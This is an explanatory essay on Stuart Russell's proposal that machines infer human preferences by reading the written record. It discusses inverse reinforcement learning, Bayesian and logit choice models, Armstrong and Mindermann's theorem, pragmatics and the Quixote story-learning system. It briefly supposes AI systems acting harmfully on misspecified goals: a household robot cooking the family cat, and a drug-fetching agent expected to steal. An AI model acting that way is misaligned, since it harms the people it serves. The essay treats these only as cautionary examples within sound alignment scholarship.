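# The Written Human Record as Evidence of Human Preferences

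## What is the proposal that machines learn preferences by reading?

Several AI researchers have proposed that machines could learn what people want by reading what people have written, including ledgers, laws, histories, novels, newspapers and the web. The best-known version comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook, who set it out in interviews, talks and a book between 2015 and 2019. Most of what people write is about other people, including what they did, what they gave up, and who approved or objected. A machine that could interpret all this might learn much of what people care about without anyone having to list it by hand.

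In the older approach, which Russell calls the standard model of AI, engineers specify an objective and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. This worked while machines were weak, since their makers could switch them off, correct the objective and try again. But any stated objective leaves things out. Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) gives the example of a household robot looking after children while their parent works late. The children are hungry and the refrigerator is empty. The robot has information about the family cat's nutritional value but none about its sentimental value, so it cooks the cat for dinner. No parent would have thought to forbid this in advance, but anyone who has read a few children's books knows how families feel about their pets.

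### Russell's three principles

In place of the standard model, Russell offers three principles for people who design AI systems:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

A preference, in this sense, is a person's ranking of possible outcomes, whether or not the person can state it. Russell explains this with a thought experiment in which you watch two films, each showing in full detail a future life you might lead. You could say which life you would rather have, or that you do not mind. A liking for aisle seats and a wish for one's grandchildren to live in peace are both preferences. Russell avoids the word "values" because it suggests a moral code installed in the machine. He instead has in mind billions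 of separate predictive models, one for each person. He admits that this notion of preference is an idealisation, since nobody is born with the preferences they hold as an adult.

Russell uses an example to show how the uncertainty in the second principle gives a robot a reason to defer to its owner. A robot assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel for its owner, Harriet. It does not know how much she would like the place, and treats every net value from −40 to +60 as equally likely. Booking at once is worth +10 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. The robot can also propose the booking and let Harriet veto it. She will veto it in the 40 percent of cases where the value to her is negative. In the other 60 percent the average value is +30, so waiting for her answer is worth 0.6 × 30, or +18, which is more than either alternative.

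In the same calculation, suppose that misleading books had left the robot with a range of 0 to +60. Booking at once and asking first would then both come to +30, so the robot would have no reason to ask. Misleading evidence can therefore do more harm than missing evidence, because it can remove the incentive to check.

Russell gives two reasons for the third principle. First, it would hardly make sense to say that a person had a preference if it made no difference to any choice they made or might make. Second, a machine that knew nothing about what people want could do nothing for them. An observer learns something about a person's preferences when that person chooses sausage pizza over pineapple pizza.

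Cameras and keyboards capture some of what people do now, near a device. Most human choices happened out of range of any device, many of them centuries ago, and what survives of them is largely what somebody wrote down. Writing also records what other people thought of an act, which footage often doesn't. Russell emphasized this in a 2015 essay for the website Edge, drawing a comparison with customary international law, which lawyers derive not from states' habits alone but from what states habitually do out of a sense of obligation.

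### Working backwards from behaviour

To learn preferences from choices, a machine can use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from observed behaviour the goals that would explain it. Russell traces his interest to 1997, when he and two colleagues were discussing how to simulate the movements of flies and cockroaches. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a score and finds the behaviour that maximises it, but none of them knew what score a cockroach was maximising. While walking downhill to a supermarket in Berkeley, Russell noticed how the slope and the broken paving changed his gait, and realised that they needed to infer the score from the behaviour, which they already had. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) formally states the task as extracting a reward function, a rule that assigns a score to each situation, from behaviour assumed to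 be optimal.

Russell often uses coffee as an example. A household robot sees its owner get out of bed, grind some brown things in a machine, do something with steam and milk, and then look happy. The robot should conclude that the owner wants coffee in the morning.

Usually the conclusion is a matter of degree. In another of Russell's examples, a robot starts out very unsure whether Harriet prefers aisle seats. She accepts the window seat the airline gave her without opening the seat map. If she cared much about the aisle, she would probably have looked, so the robot raises its estimate of the probability that she is indifferent or prefers the window. It remains uncertain, because she may have been in a hurry. This is Bayesian reasoning, which starts with a probability for each possible explanation and adjusts those probabilities as evidence comes in.

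Working out someone's goal is different from copying their behaviour. Russell's colleague Pieter Abbeel used inverse reinforcement learning to get model helicopters to perform loops and spirals. Replaying an expert pilot's control movements worked badly, since flying conditions never repeat exactly. Abbeel's algorithm inferred the path the pilot was trying to fly, and then flew it better than the pilot, who reacted more slowly and kept making small errors.

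Errors also make the inference hard. In his talk *3 principles for creating safer AI* (2017), Russell gave the example of Lee Sedol, a champion of the board game Go who lost to a computer program. An observer who assumed that Lee always chose the best move for his purposes would have to conclude that he wanted to lose. To interpret his actions correctly, the observer needs a model of how people think, including the limits of their thinking. Books are full of such mistakes, and their authors rarely point them out.

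### What Russell says about the written record

Russell made the proposal in an interview, Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). Asked where a machine might get an approximation of human values, he named inverse reinforcement learning and pointed to the amount of information in books, films and the web about what people do and how others regard it. From these, he said, a machine could learn "who wins medals, who goes to jail, and why." The "why" matters most because the reasons that judges, neighbours and novelists give for a punishment show what people were trying to protect, while a list of prisoners shows only which acts a state punishes.

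*Human Compatible* states the proposal more fully, as part of Russell's case for optimism. He writes that data for learning preferences are abundant. Machines can gather direct evidence by observing people. The most obvious indirect evidence is the record of books, films and broadcasts, which he describes as "almost entirely concerned with people doing things (and other people being upset about it)". Even the dullest Sumerian and Egyptian records, of copper ingots traded for sacks of barley, give some insight into how people ranked one commodity against another.

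Russell's "almost entirely" is an impression, as he offers no count. His copper example is still well chosen because it needs no commentary. The entry records a choice and what each party gave up, barley for one and copper for the other. A novel offers far more about motive, but much less assurance that anyone made the choices it describes.

Russell acknowledges the obvious difficulties. The record includes propaganda, fiction, political statements and the ravings of lunatics, and even honest writers may be deluded. He replies that a machine has no reason to take any of it at face value. It should treat a communication as a move in a game, made for a purpose, and consider what would have led the writer to make it. Writers gain by telling the truth in some games and by lying in many others.

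The reply is sound as far as it goes, but it enlarges the task. To discount a piece of propaganda, the machine needs some idea of what the propagandist wanted, which is itself a preference it has to infer. It must work out writers' beliefs, motives and honesty together from the same texts. Russell points to the way people have arranged the physical world as a second body of indirect evidence, which might serve as a check. An alien who visited Earth while everyone was away could infer from the carpets that people like warm, soft floors, and from the vases standing well away from table edges that people don't want vases to break.

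The proposal is for machines to learn only part of what people prefer by reading. In a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell said that machines could build from books "a general prior about human preferences", meaning a starting estimate that holds for people at large. Contact with a particular person would then refine it. For example, the machine might learn that she is a vegan, and then that she voted for Donald Trump, and it would have to account for both facts. In the Edge essay, the machine reads before it takes any serious action, and it also has a long conversation with the people concerned.

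### Other versions of the idea

Hibbard (2015) made a similar proposal in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a book first released in 2014. He argued that people cannot adequately describe their values in any set of rules. His evidence included an experiment in which men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenters sometimes secretly handed them the rejected photograph, and many of the men happily explained a choice they had not made. Hibbard expected machines to learn values better from data than from rules, as had happened in machine translation, where programs that followed linguists' rules did poorly and programs that learned statistically from large samples of real usage did well.

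Hibbard's data differ from Russell's, however. He wanted a first program to observe living people as they talk and go about their lives, and to build a model of them without acting on the world. A second program would then act, guided by the ratings that the modelled people give to possible futures. He also wanted it to keep relearning those ratings, and asked whether anyone would want today's world run on the prejudices of past centuries, a question that applies directly to any scheme that begins with old books.

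Other researchers relied more directly on text. According to *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), Riedl and Harrison used crowdsourced stories because stories carry a culture's values implicitly. Eric Drexler took up Russell's suggestion in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He proposed training systems on news, history, fiction, advice columns, law and philosophy to predict what people would approve or disapprove of. Such a predictor would have no goals of its own, and other systems could consult it before acting, much as a company consults its lawyers.

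### Machines that now read

In 2017, Russell still regarded machines that read with understanding as a future development. Language models have since been trained on a large share of the digitised written record. Three terms describe how developers make these models.

In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large corpus. Given "The jury found the thief", it learns to assign a high probability to "guilty". The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. Asked for the capital of Peru, it may answer, or it may add four more geography questions, because lists of questions are common in its corpus. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant with chosen behaviour. Developers might show people two replies to the same request, ask which is better, and adjust the model to produce more replies like the preferred one.

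None of this is inverse reinforcement learning as Ng and Russell defined it. Predicting the next word does not require a reward function or a ranking of outcomes, though a model may predict a character's next move better if it represents what the character wants.

### Three separate claims

Russell's proposal joins three claims that can fail independently:

1. The written record contains the evidence about what people prefer.
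2. A machine can extract that evidence.
3. A machine that has extracted it will serve the preferences it found.

If no scribe recorded what Sumerian field hands wanted, a machine can't learn it from the tablets, however well it reads. Russell conceded part of this after his 2017 talk, when he called books "very biased" in the evidence they contain. A machine can also fail to learn preferences from rich evidence, because several accounts of what people want may fit the same text equally well. For example, someone watching a man repeat a withdrawal at a cash machine might suspect theft, or an attempt to get round the daily limit, until they see a film camera and realize he is acting.

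Knowing what people want does not oblige a machine to provide it. Confidence tricksters, for example, are often excellent judges of what their victims want. Drexler warns that the broad understanding that would help a system anticipate human approval could create enormous risks if an autonomous corporation that pursued only profit had it. Russell's first principle addresses this problem by making human preferences the machine's sole objective before it reads anything. He adds that a robot watching its owner make coffee should learn that the owner wants coffee without coming to want any itself. Engineers have to build in this objective because the machine does not acquire it by reading. In 2023, Russell himself raised doubts about whether they had done so in language models, which learn by imitating human text.

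## How can a text be evidence of what people want?

Imagine that a Sumerian scribe pressed three sentences into a clay tablet: "In the dry year the steward sold the temple's grain at three times the price. The widows shouted at him in the gate. He was a greedy man." The tablet is an invention, but a reader could learn about people's preferences from one like it in four ways:

1. From the deed described. The steward chose silver over the goodwill of his neighbours. His customers gave up three times the usual silver, so they wanted grain very badly.
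2. From the reactions of others. Shouting at an official was probably risky and the widows did it anyway, so they minded a great deal.
3. From the writer's judgement. By calling the steward greedy, the scribe shows that he, or the people he wrote for, thought there was a limit to what a man should charge in a famine.
4. From the act of writing. The scribe spent clay and time on this event and not on another, with some reader in mind. If he worked for the steward's successor, he may have wanted to make the new man look good.

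The reader has only the tablet. The sale, the shouting and the verdict all come from the scribe, so they aren't three independent pieces of evidence. If he made up the sale, he could just as easily have made up the widows. He was also more likely to write about a steward who overcharged than about one who didn't, and this reporting bias distorts any count of such events.

The inference is easiest to follow in a text with almost no reactions or judgements, such as Russell's record of copper traded for barley.

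### From a ledger entry to a preference

An observer can reason from a text to a preference with Bayes' rule:

P(preference | text) = P(text | preference) × P(preference) / P(text)

P(preference) is the probability the observer gave the preference before reading the text. P(text | preference) is the probability that this text would exist if people had that preference. P(text) is the same for every candidate preference and only makes the probabilities add up to one. The rule gives more weight to preferences that would make the text more probable.

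To apply it, the observer needs a model of how preferences lead to choices. The usual one is noisily rational choice, in which people pick better options more often than worse ones, but not always. For an offer that someone can accept or refuse, the model is:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × d))

Here d is the gain in value from accepting, and b is how reliably the person chooses. When b is zero, the person chooses at random, as if tossing a coin. When b is very large, they take every offer that is better than nothing and refuse the rest. Economists call this the logit model. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive its general form from the modest assumption that a person's choices come on average within some fixed distance of the best one available.

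Suppose a merchant offers a farmer one copper ingot for three sacks of barley on ten occasions, and the farmer accepts eight times. Rearranging the formula gives b × d = ln(P / (1 − P)). When P is 0.8, b × d is ln 4, or about 1.39. This is positive, so the farmer generally prefers the ingot to the three sacks.

Bayes' rule shows how firmly the observer should believe this. Suppose a farmer who favours the trade accepts it 80 percent of the time, an indifferent farmer accepts it half the time, and the observer at first thinks the two equally likely. One acceptance raises the probability that the farmer favours the trade from 50 to about 62 percent. Eight acceptances in ten offers raise it to about 87 percent.

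But no number of offers on these terms will separate b from d. A careful farmer with b = 1.39 and a gain of 1 accepts 80 percent of the time, and so does a careless one with b = 0.139 and a gain of 10. This is a failure of identifiability, which means that no amount of such data can single out one explanation. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same ambiguity in competitive games, where a highly rational player with little at stake behaves exactly like an erratic player with a lot at stake. Bierlaire explains in a teaching note, *Derivation of the logit model*, that analysts commonly set the reliability figure to 1 and estimate everything else relative to it. He adds that the figure still exists even though the data cannot identify it.

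The observer could still learn how the farmer values an ingot relative to barley. Suppose the merchant had also asked for four sacks on ten other occasions, and the farmer had accepted five times. An acceptance rate of one half means that d is zero, so an ingot is worth about four sacks to him whatever b is. Russell claimed only that such records give some insight into how people ranked commodities, and on this model he is right. But the observer can't learn how much a sack of barley mattered to this farmer compared with his neighbour, and a machine would need that comparison before it took barley from one and gave it to the other.

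To estimate b separately, researchers need some cases in which they already know what the person wants. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls this a calibration reward function. If the observer could assume that the farmer preferred more silver to less, it could count how often he took the lower of two bids for the same barley. Estimating b is worthwhile because *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that a robot that assumed a default value inferred people's goals poorly. A fitted value of b also roughly accounted for many known systematic biases. Researchers can set up the calibration with living people, but with the dead they can do it only if someone recorded the options, such as the farmer's bids.

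Real ledgers are harder to interpret because they generally list completed trades and leave out refusals. Eight entries might come from ten offers or from eighty. If there were eighty, the farmer accepted only a tenth of them, so b × d is about −2.2 and he was on the whole against the trade, which is the opposite of what we would conclude if there were ten.

### When the same entry has a different cause

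Suppose instead that the merchant had brought soldiers, who would have beaten the farmer if he refused. The scribe might still write "one ingot, three sacks". The farmer did choose the better of his options, but he was choosing between the trade and a beating, rather than between the copper and his barley. An observer who doesn't know about the soldiers will conclude that he wanted the copper more than the barley.

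Or suppose the entry is again the same, but the merchant used false weights, so the farmer thought a seven-unit ingot weighed ten. He was willing to pay three sacks for ten units of copper, but an archaeologist who weighed the ingot and read the ledger would conclude that he was willing to pay three sacks for seven.

So the observer has to work out what the farmer believed, what his alternatives were and how reliably he chose, while also trying to learn what he wanted. *Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”*, a sympathetic review of Russell's book by someone who had spent two summers at his research centre, raises this concern. It says that his approach demands getting "component after component 'right enough'". A large enough archive, with letters, contracts and complaints about merchants, could often sort these explanations out, but a mathematical result limits how much an archive can do by itself.

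### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) divides a person into a reward function and a planner. The reward function scores outcomes by how much the person wants them. The planner turns those wants into actions, and includes all of the person's skill, haste, forgetfulness and bias. Together they produce a policy, which is what the person would do in every situation. An observer sees the policy and tries to recover the reward function from it.

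Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is that a planner can ignore the reward function and always output the policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

In the ledger formula, for example, a farmer who likes copper and usually acts on it accepts 80 percent of the time. So does a farmer who dislikes copper just as much and usually does the opposite of what he wants, because making both b and d negative leaves their product unchanged. Reading the ledger as evidence that a farmer likes copper therefore assumes that b is positive, meaning that he usually does what he wants.

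More data would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are milder. For instance, if people chose perfectly, an observer could narrow down their goals by seeing them act in enough different environments. That method fails once the observer has to allow for mistakes of an unknown kind.

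Scientists with too many explanations usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and find three absurd explanations that are about as short as any can be:

- The person wants nothing, and just behaves as they do.
- The person's only wish is to do exactly what they in fact do, and they always succeed.
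- The person's only wish is to avoid doing what they in fact do, and they always fail.

Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. A sensible explanation also has to specify which actions were mistakes and how large the mistakes were. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for unrelated goods, an effect called anchoring. A full account of people's wants and errors would have to include how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

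The claim that sensible explanations are longer than absurd ones is a conjecture, and the arguments for it are qualitative. The same reasoning would also seem to make simplicity useless in physics, which has its own absurd theories, such as one in which the universe starts out empty and the only law is a list of everything that will ever happen. Few people accept that conclusion about physics. Perhaps the shortest description of human behaviour does rely on what people actually want.

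However, another of Armstrong and Mindermann's results doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing every want in the sensible explanation, and also reversing the planner so that it pursues the opposite of what it is given, produces an explanation that predicts the same behaviour and is hardly any longer. A physicist can accept two theories that predict the same events, but the difference matters for a machine meant to act on people's wants, because one explanation would have it do the reverse of the other. Drawing on earlier work, they also show that whatever a machine does, if it has no assumptions about the planner, there is a reward function it can't rule out on which its shortfall is at least half the worst possible.

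A hand of poker illustrates the problem. Alice holds two kings, which give her a full house, and she loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting with great confidence, and Alice calls. If she was working from the odds, she expected to win and wants the money. If she was going by Bob's manner, she expected to lose, and may want to flatter him because she is in love with him. These opposite aims lead to the same move. You could tell which one she had if you could inspect the procedure in her head and see whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour.

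A normative assumption would settle such cases. Armstrong and Mindermann use the term for a belief about which wants are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational, that nobody can derive from observation. Noisy rationality is one such assumption, but they consider it too strong because people make systematic errors as well as random ones. A weaker one would start from noisy rationality and adapt the model of the planner to the errors found. They point out that people constantly judge one another's motives and mistakes, and largely agree, so people must already share assumptions of this kind. Russell suggests that some of these come from a child's ability to use its own mind as a model of its mother's, an advantage machines don't have. The child can reason that if it wanted a certain thing, it would do just what she is doing.

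*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges the assumption that a planner's reward function can represent human preferences, because some of our values resist measurement on a common scale and we construct many preferences as we go along. If so, a daughter who writes a letter weighing her career against her duty to her parents may be forming a preference as she writes, rather than reporting one she already had.

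### Do regrets and confessions supply the missing assumptions?

Letters, diaries and memoirs often record regrets, which a ledger does not. If Alice lost a game and wrote in her diary that night, "I let him win, and he never even looked at me", most readers would feel sure that she lost on purpose, hoping he would notice her. People also write down what they believed ("he swore it weighed ten"), what forced them to act ("the soldiers stood at the door") and what they think of other people's mistakes. The written record therefore seems to contain exactly the information that behaviour lacks.

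Writing is hard to use as evidence of what people want because it is also behaviour. In the theorem, the policy covers everything a person does, including what they write in their diary. A planner that makes a person act against their wants can also make them write that they want the opposite.

Armstrong's blog post *Normative assumptions: regret* describes someone who has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone. They say they are happy with the gift if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the iPhone. Without further assumptions, these statements are compatible with preferring either one, because the person might just like saying those words on those occasions. If we assume that expressions of regret are accurate, it follows that the person values the sword more, but not that they are rational. They may want the sword, want to lie about it, and fail to lie successfully.

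Repeated observation now becomes useful. If the person also tends to take steps to get swords, and their words and actions keep agreeing, the explanation that they are rational becomes simpler than its rivals. With one assumption about regret, data and simplicity can therefore help show what a person wants, which they could not do without it. This is the most encouraging result in this literature for anyone who hopes to learn from texts.

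Armstrong then asks whether the assumption is correct, and answers "kinda". A person who has just unwrapped a present from a beloved but formal relative will say they are delighted, whether or not they are. The observer therefore needs an account of when people mean what they say, which soon becomes so complicated that the benefit of simplicity disappears. The written record has the same problem on a larger scale. The sentence "I was wrong" may appear in a politician's memoirs, a prisoner's plea for mercy and a private diary, and should carry different weight in each.

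One possible fix is to train a machine on examples that people have labelled as honest or dishonest. In a second post, *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives*, Armstrong objects that these labels are also human statements, and people who mislead when they talk about their values can also mislead when they talk about their honesty.

Armstrong also shows how much unstated judgement goes into calling something a mistake. If people pay more for a product after hearing a high random number, nearly everyone calls that a bias. If they pay more because the seller complimented them, or less because the seller insulted them, it is less clear whether that is a bias. If the insult and their response will be broadcast to the world, refusing to pay seems perfectly sensible. The change in behaviour could be the same in all three cases, but we judge it differently because of our views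 about which circumstances ought to matter to a person, and he expects those views to differ between cultures. *Other versions of no free lunch in value learning*, a short post, concludes that no simple definition can tell a bias from a preference unless it connects with human judgement.

Texts contain many human judgements about folly, weakness and honest error, and a system trained to predict the next word might learn to predict those judgements well. But the texts can't establish whether the system should treat these judgements as evidence of what people want, or which ones it should believe when they conflict. Once the designers have decided that, the system can learn a great deal from the texts about what people want.

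Emotional passages are a good example of what a reader can learn by making a few assumptions. Russell describes an angry mother, Harriet, who slaps her ten-year-old daughter and may regret it immediately. As a choice, the slap is poor evidence of anything Harriet wants. But she may have been angry because the girl refused to do her homework, and Harriet badly wants the girl to have a better chance in life than she had herself. A reader who understands anger can learn about that hope from the slap, even though Harriet would take it back.

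### Reading a text as a move in a game

Russell proposes that machines deal with unreliable texts by treating each communication as a move in a game. He illustrates this with a game in which Harriet makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each while Robbie the robot watches. Robbie then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Harriet's preferences determine the value of everything produced, and Robbie has to satisfy them without being told what they are.

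Suppose Harriet values a paperclip at 45 cents and a staple at 55. On her own, she would make two staples, worth $1.10. With Robbie watching, she makes one of each, worth $1.00, because he will then make 50 of each, worth $50. If she made two staples, he would make 90 more, worth $49.50. She therefore gives up 10 cents to gain 50. In the solution to the game, she makes one of each whenever a paperclip is worth between 44.6 and 55.4 cents to her. An observer who didn't realise she was signalling would conclude that she valued the two exactly equally, since only then would one of each be a best choice for someone working alone.

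Like Harriet, writers choose their words for the effect on a reader. But unlike Robbie, a machine that reads an old letter is not one of the players. The letter was a move in a game between the writer and somebody else, and the machine has to work out what that game was. Harriet also has no reason to mislead Robbie, who wants what she wants, whereas a debtor writing to his creditor has many reasons to mislead him.

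Jeon and colleagues offer a general method for this kind of reading, which they call reward-rational implicit choice. For anything a person does, the observer asks what else they could have done and what outcome each option would have led to. The observer then assumes that people choose options with better outcomes more often, by the same noisy rule as before. For example, someone who switches off a robot could have let it carry on, so the robot should infer that they preferred it to stop there, even though they never said so.

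The same method applies to words. Suppose you tell a robot, "Do not go into the water." Taken literally, the instruction allows the robot either to stand still for ever or to walk along the shore to its destination. But if you had wanted it to stand still, you could have said "Stay where you are," so your choice of words suggests that you didn't want that.

Suppose, for illustration, that the outcome you want is worth 1, the other is worth 0, b is 2, and you can say only those two sentences. After the warning about the water, the robot is equally likely to stand still or walk, so the warning has an expected value of 0.5 whichever you want. "Stay where you are" is worth 1 if you want the robot to stand still and 0 if you want it to walk. By the formula, you would choose the warning about 27 percent of the time if you wanted the robot to stand still and 73 percent of the time if you wanted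 it to walk. If the robot initially considered the two equally likely, hearing the warning should make it 73 percent sure that you want it to walk.

Linguists call such reasoning pragmatic because it considers why the speaker chose a sentence as well as what the sentence literally means. Jeon and colleagues show that their treatment of language is equivalent to a standard model of pragmatic reasoning, the rational speech acts model. This gives Russell's advice a precise form. Besides asking whether a sentence is true, the observer can ask what the writer would have written if they had wanted something else.

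The weak point in inferring preferences from the written record is the list of alternatives the writer had. Jeon and colleagues warn that an observer who guesses this list wrongly may draw the wrong conclusion. A court poet who praises the king, for example, may have been free to write satire. In that case, his praise is evidence that he admired the king, or at least wanted the king's money. But if satirists were executed, he would have written praise whatever he thought of the king. The probability of the text is then the same for every opinion he might have held, so by Bayes' rule it should not change the observer's beliefs about his opinion. The poem is the same in both cases, so the observer has to learn from another source whether the poet was free to write satire.

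The question about outcomes is also harder to answer for books than for robots. An instruction to a robot leads to a fairly definite set of movements, but it is much less obvious what outcome a poet was choosing when he wrote an elegy. Jeon and colleagues do not claim that their method suits every kind of human behaviour. It is most promising for texts with an evident practical purpose, such as petitions, contracts, advertisements and complaints.

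A person's decision to write something down is also evidence of what they want. Jeon and colleagues note that when a person has several ways to correct a robot, their choice among them is informative too, and someone who hits the off switch presumably thought a gentle correction wouldn't work. Similarly, a tenant who pays a scribe to draw up a petition could have complained to a neighbour for free. The expense is evidence of how much the tenant minded, even if half the petition is exaggeration.

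### From people in general to one person

Russell wants machines to predict what each individual would prefer. Most texts are about somebody else, so they can usually give at most a starting estimate, which he calls a prior. How useful the prior is depends on how the machine should revise it, and texts can leave that open too.

If the ten offers had instead gone to ten different farmers whose names the scribe didn't record, the eight acceptances could mean that all ten felt mildly in favour of the trade and each had an 80 percent chance of accepting. They could also mean that eight would always accept and two would always refuse. *Choice theory*, a set of lecture slides from the Swiss university EPFL, says that apparent randomness in choices may come from the people choosing or from what the analyst doesn't know, such as how their tastes differ. Hess and Train (2017) explain that even with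 better data, analysts can't separate differences in people's overall reliability from other differences between them.

An eleventh farmer will accept a first offer with a probability of 80 percent, whether all farmers are alike or come in two types. The difference matters if he refuses. If all farmers are alike, the machine should treat the refusal as chance and still predict an 80 percent probability that he will accept the next offer. If there are two types, he is one of those who never accept, and the machine should stop making him offers. The text supports the starting estimate of 80 percent but doesn't show how quickly to abandon it.

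Russell relied on the distinction between groups and individuals in a later exchange with Nathan Gardels, the editor of Noema Magazine, who had argued that no single set of values suits all peoples. As Gardels reports in *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell replied that nobody he knew of in the field intended to install one. A system that added up everyone's preferences would act on the supposed communitarian values of Chinese people when its action affected only them, and on the supposed individualism of Americans when it affected only Americans. Russell's word "supposed" is apt, because a machine would pick up such generalisations from books, and they will be wrong about many Chinese and American people.

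Individuals may not know their own preferences either. Russell's example is the durian, a fruit that one writer he quotes ranked above "all other fruits of the world" and another likened to sewage and stale vomit. He had avoided tasting it and didn't know whether he would like it. A machine that read everything ever written about durians would learn that people disagree strongly about them, but it would need evidence about Russell to predict his reaction. He suggests comparing his DNA with that of durian lovers and haters, or tasting the fruit himself.

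## What can a machine learn from fiction?

At a picnic in Jane Austen's novel *Emma*, the heroine jokes that a poor neighbour, Miss Bates, talks too much. Her friend Mr Knightley tells her that she has behaved badly, and she cries on the way home. Austen made up the whole scene, including Mr Knightley's disapproval, so it doesn't give an observer a real choice from which to infer someone's preferences, as the trade in Russell's barley record does.

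Austen's own choices were real, though. She wrote the scene for strangers, and she needed them to wince at Emma's joke and then forgive her for it. Readers who saw nothing wrong in mocking a poor woman would have been bored by Mr Knightley's rebuke and confused by Emma's tears. The scene is evidence of what Austen expected her readers to admire, fear or forgive. She could have been wrong, but novelists who misjudge their readers tend to lose them, so a book that many people finished and recommended is better evidence than a manuscript nobody wanted.

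### Filling in what a story leaves out

Arthur Conan Doyle didn't need to say that Sherlock Holmes has two nostrils, because readers assume it. The philosopher David Lewis (1978), in *Truth in fiction*, proposed a rule for such cases. Something is true in the Holmes stories if it holds in all the possible worlds where someone tells the stories as known fact and that otherwise differ least from our own. García-Carpintero, in *Truth in Fiction Reprised*, gives another example: Holmes takes longer to walk from Baker Street to Waterloo than to Paddington, because Waterloo is farther away in the real London.

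Lewis also offered a second version, which uses the worlds closest to what the story's original community believed. The difference matters when a machine reads old stories. Suppose a village tale praises a girl for running away from an old woman whom her neighbours call a witch. If we fill the story's gaps with facts about the real world, the old woman was harmless, and the villagers seem to have admired the girl for being rude to her. But the villagers believed the woman was a witch, so to them the girl was running for her life, and they admired her good sense. A machine needs this second reading to learn what the villagers wanted.

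Lewis was writing about facts, but readers fill in what people want in much the same way. Austen doesn't have to explain that people dislike being laughed at in company. This makes fiction hard for a reader who doesn't already know such things. Riedl (2016) points out in *Computational Narrative Intelligence* that writers leave out whatever they assume everyone knows. A news story about a bank robbery gives the details that set it apart from other robberies, so a machine could read many such stories without learning what most robberies have in common. Riedl adds that people often tell a story because something unexpected happened, and that the normal case may be the opposite of the one they tell. This is reporting bias again, so a machine that only counts events in novels will get the norm backwards.

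### Whose view is it?

Some narrators lie. *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"* (Lewis, 1983) discusses a song in which Ugly Dave, an old stockman, boasts about his riding, whipping, branding and shearing until he is "duke of every blasted thing". Listeners understand that Dave is lying, though the words would be the same if the singer were pretending to be Dave telling the truth. Lewis agreed with the listeners but could not explain how they know.

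García-Carpintero argues that only an account of what the author is doing in making the fiction can settle such cases. Readers rely here on what the American critic Wayne Booth called the implied author, the person they imagine behind the whole book, whose values would explain why someone wrote it that way. The implied author's opinions can differ from those of any character. Much of Jane Austen's *Emma* follows the heroine's own opinions, including her certainty that the clergyman Mr Elton loves her friend Harriet, which proves wrong when he proposes to Emma. A machine that took each sentence at face value would conclude that Austen thought Emma a good judge of other people's feelings.

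In satire, the whole text may recommend what its author detests. In *A Modest Proposal* (1729), Jonathan Swift suggests, in the voice of a sensible economist, that poor Irish families sell their babies as food. Readers conclude that he was attacking indifference to the poor, largely because he is so unlikely to have wanted anyone to eat babies. To infer this, they must already know a good deal about what people want. A machine could learn that from plainer texts, so it might still interpret Swift correctly. A mock-serious pamphlet in favour of lower taxes on the rich would be much harder to recognise as satire, because plenty of people sincerely want lower taxes on the rich.

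### Quixote and the trip to the pharmacy

Quixote, the best-known early attempt to train a machine on stories, avoided all these problems by using very simple stories. Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison of the Georgia Institute of Technology presented the system in 2016. The researchers pay online workers to write many short accounts of the same activity. Software groups sentences with similar meanings into events and discards sentences that fit no group. It then works out which events must come before others and which never occur in the same story. The result is a plot graph, a map of all the acceptable ways the activity could go. In a plot graph for buying medicine, for example, getting a prescription comes before buying the strong drugs, and buying the strong drugs rules out buying the weak ones.

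Quixote turns the plot graph into a tree that contains every story the graph allows. An artificial agent then practises in a simulated world and earns a reward for each action that takes it further along a branch. In this method, the stories set the limits of acceptable behaviour, and the agent can choose the most efficient course within them. Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for a goal that would explain every example.

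Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Towards Learning From Stories*, tried the method in a simulated world with a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The agent had to bring home drugs, preferably strong ones, which it could either buy with money and a prescription or steal. Harrison and Riedl reasoned that an agent rewarded only for getting the strong drugs would tend to steal them, since stealing takes the fewest steps, but they report no run in which this happened.

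They also wrote the plot graph for this test by hand, so the agent did not learn from stories people had told. The graph allowed 213 possible stories. For each new event, the agent earned 10 points multiplied by the share of those stories that contained it, and it lost a point for anything else. After 200,000 practice runs, the agent went to the clinic for a prescription, to the bank for money, to the pharmacy for the strong drugs and then home. If the clinic gave it no prescription, it tried the doctor. If that failed, it bought the weak drugs.

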